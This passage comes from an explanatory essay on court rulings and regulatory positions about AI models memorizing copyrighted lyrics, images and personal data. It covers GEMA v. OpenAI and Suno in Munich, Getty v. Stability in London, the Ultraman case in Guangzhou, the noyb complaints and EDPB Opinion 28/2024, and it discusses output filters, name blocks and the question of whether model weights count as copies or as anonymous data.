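The Munich regional court (LG München I) had to decide that second question under German law in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), better known as *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were. Web search was off, so the answers had to come from the models.

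OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from the whole of their training data and don't store particular texts. It also said GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by setting up custom chatbots as experts who knew all song lyrics. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose short answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI's questions had supplied the words one at a time, while GEMA's had supplied little more than a title.

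The parties agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. The judges compared them with the chatbot's answers and ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. For five songs, the answers contained most of the lyrics. But for Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", the court relied on four lines totalling 15 words, and for "36 Grad", on a 25-word chorus that the model followed with an invented verse. Both matches fall short of the usual 37-word standard, although GEMA did not give the models a passage to continue. They are good evidence that the models had memorized parts of these two songs, but weaker evidence for the court's statement that training had absorbed the lyrics completely.

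Under German law, a work has been reproduced if it is physically fixed in a form that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical aids. The judges held that a model's weights can meet this definition, and compared them to an MP3 file, which discards part of the recorded sound, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. GEMA did not have to identify where in the model a song was stored.

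The judges added that a copy exists even if reading it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. By that reasoning, a model could be an unlawful copy even if a perfect filter kept every user from seeing the lyrics. But the filter would make the copy harder to prove, since GEMA's evidence consisted of chatbot answers.

European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to find patterns. The judges accepted that it can cover copies made to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover memorized lyrics, because a copy that remains in the model serves no further analysis. The court said that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

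OpenAI told the court that it adjusts its models after training to prevent unwanted outputs, but that it cannot undo the training and that no current method can make a model unlearn particular content. The court still ordered it to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A separate part of the order forbids reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. The judges also refused a six-month grace period. GEMA had sent its warning letter a year earlier, and OpenAI itself estimated that training a new model takes six months. The judges noted that OpenAI could also buy a licence, which would make the copy lawful without changing the model's weights.

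The Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers. It accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompts are as simple as these were. American judges may be less concerned about the copying of a few lines. Judge Chhabria thought 50 words were too few to harm the market for a book, while the Munich judges found that 15 words of "Männer" were original enough to be protected on their own. However, the two courts were answering different questions about texts of very different lengths.

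OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice could also affect the outcome, because the German rules implement European directives. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, mentions a related case then pending there, C-250/25.

### A music generator with a lyrics filter

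GEMA won a second case in the same court, this time against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs. The judgment of July 31, LG München I (2026), concerned six works, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and Suno had produced recordings that GEMA considered recognizable versions of the songs.

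Suno objected that GEMA had made 338 attempts, 176 of them for a single song, and that the lyrics determined much of the rhythm and melody. GEMA, which had chosen the most striking result for each song, replied that lyrics fix little more than which syllables are stressed. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often an ordinary user would get such a recording, but less for deciding whether the model had memorized the tune, provided the match is too close to be chance. The objection about the lyrics is more serious, because the prompt may have supplied part of what was attributed to the model's memory, as the plot summaries may have done in the fine-tuning study.

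Suno also said that its guardrails included restrictions on artists' names, a procedure for reporting infringing songs, and a filter that reliably stopped users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA answered that these measures did not exist when it sued, and that in any case they dealt only with regurgitation, not memorization.

The court largely ruled for GEMA. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as reproduction outside the text-and-data-mining exception. The order forbids Suno from storing the works in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in such a model. Even an effective lyrics filter can't satisfy that part of the order.

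The judges also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States. Suno had cited *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court decided that fair use does not protect training a generator that reproduces the works it was trained on. That is close to the "different case" Alsup left open, though a German court's reading of American law does not bind American judges. The judgment was not yet final when GEMA's lawyers, RAUE (2026), announced it.

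### Photographs and cartoon characters

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of model. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty much of what it could have won on that claim.

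The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty argued that it was, because making it had involved copying, even if the finished model contained no photographs. The court disagreed because, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, Stable Diffusion does not store protected works in its weights. The court did find limited trademark infringement, because Getty's watermarks had appeared in some generated images.

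The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their headlines suggest. GEMA showed the court particular lyrics that the models could reproduce, while Getty's argument did not depend on recovering any particular photograph. Neither ruling shows that image models in general store nothing or that language models in general store all their training data. How the law should describe weights is still disputed. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, on the legal blog TechnoLlama, accepts that a reproduction took place but disagrees with some of the Munich court's language about texts being "contained" in a model.

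A Chinese court has gone furthest in accepting a keyword filter as a remedy. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The company had begun to filter the character's name, but related words still produced him. The court ordered it to extend the filter until users could not get such pictures with ordinary prompts about Ultraman. It refused to order Ultraman removed from the training data, because the company used another firm's model and had not trained it. A filter could plausibly meet the ordinary-prompts standard, though experiments with reworded requests show that a determined user would probably still get the character.

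Disney and Universal made a related argument when they sued the image generator Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025. They cited Midjourney's existing blocks on violence and nudity as evidence that it could have blocked their characters with similar tools and chose not to. Midjourney's defence was fair use.

### Correcting and erasing personal data

Data-protection law covers facts about people, whether or not anyone owns the wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate. People have a right to rectification, which lets them demand that an organization correct false data about them. They can also demand erasure on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression.

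The Austrian privacy group noyb tested these rights in April 2024 with a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date in the model, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block everything else about them. ChatGPT users had seen OpenAI block Brian Hood's name in the same way.

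A name block is poorly suited to rectification. Suppose a chatbot says that Ida Marrow was born in 1951, when she was born in 1949. If the operator blocks her name, the false year disappears from most answers, but the chatbot doesn't supply the right one. If the operator instead adds the correct date to the system prompt, users get an accurate answer, but the weights don't change. Whether that is enough depends on whether the law treats the weights as containing data about her.

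In March 2025, noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons and went to prison for it, alongside true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the false claim. noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the system and that OpenAI could not comply merely by hiding it from users. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results.

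The request combines two aims that may need different methods. As with the accusation against Hood, there may have been no false sentence in the training data to erase. Fine-tuning could make the model less likely to repeat the story, but it would not prove that the model could never invent another crime for Holmen. An authority concerned with accuracy could reasonably accept that reduction in likelihood, because the harm to Holmen came from what the chatbot told people.

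### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their weights are anonymous. Hamburg's data-protection authority supported that view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and the relations between them, but no personal data as such. On this view, people can exercise their GDPR rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

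The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a less generous position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Two probabilities have to be insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and
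2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

The assessment has to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This standard is stricter than checking a chatbot's ordinary answers but more practical than Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which requires that the weights reveal nothing about a fact. The board expects developers to document their tests, including tests for regurgitation and for attacks that reconstruct training data.

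An output filter mainly reduces the second probability and does little about the first if outsiders can get the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private has a better argument, but the test also covers what the developer itself could do. Many extraction and retraining results would be relevant evidence, although most concern novels or well-known people. A model may have memorized a famous book and still reveal nothing about a private person who appears once in the training data.

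Another part of the opinion can give the same filter more weight. Companies often justify training on personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest", which they have to balance against the interests of the people concerned. The board lists output filters among the measures that can tip this balance in a company's favour. So a filter may help make the processing lawful even if it does not make the model anonymous. If the model is not anonymous, the people in the data keep their rights to correction and erasure.

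The board did not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant" or rule on any particular model. It confirmed that authorities can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not enough, the model itself. Erasing a model removes what it memorized, but also everything else it learned, so an authority has to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. It then needs a way to tell whether that measure removed the data or only hid them.
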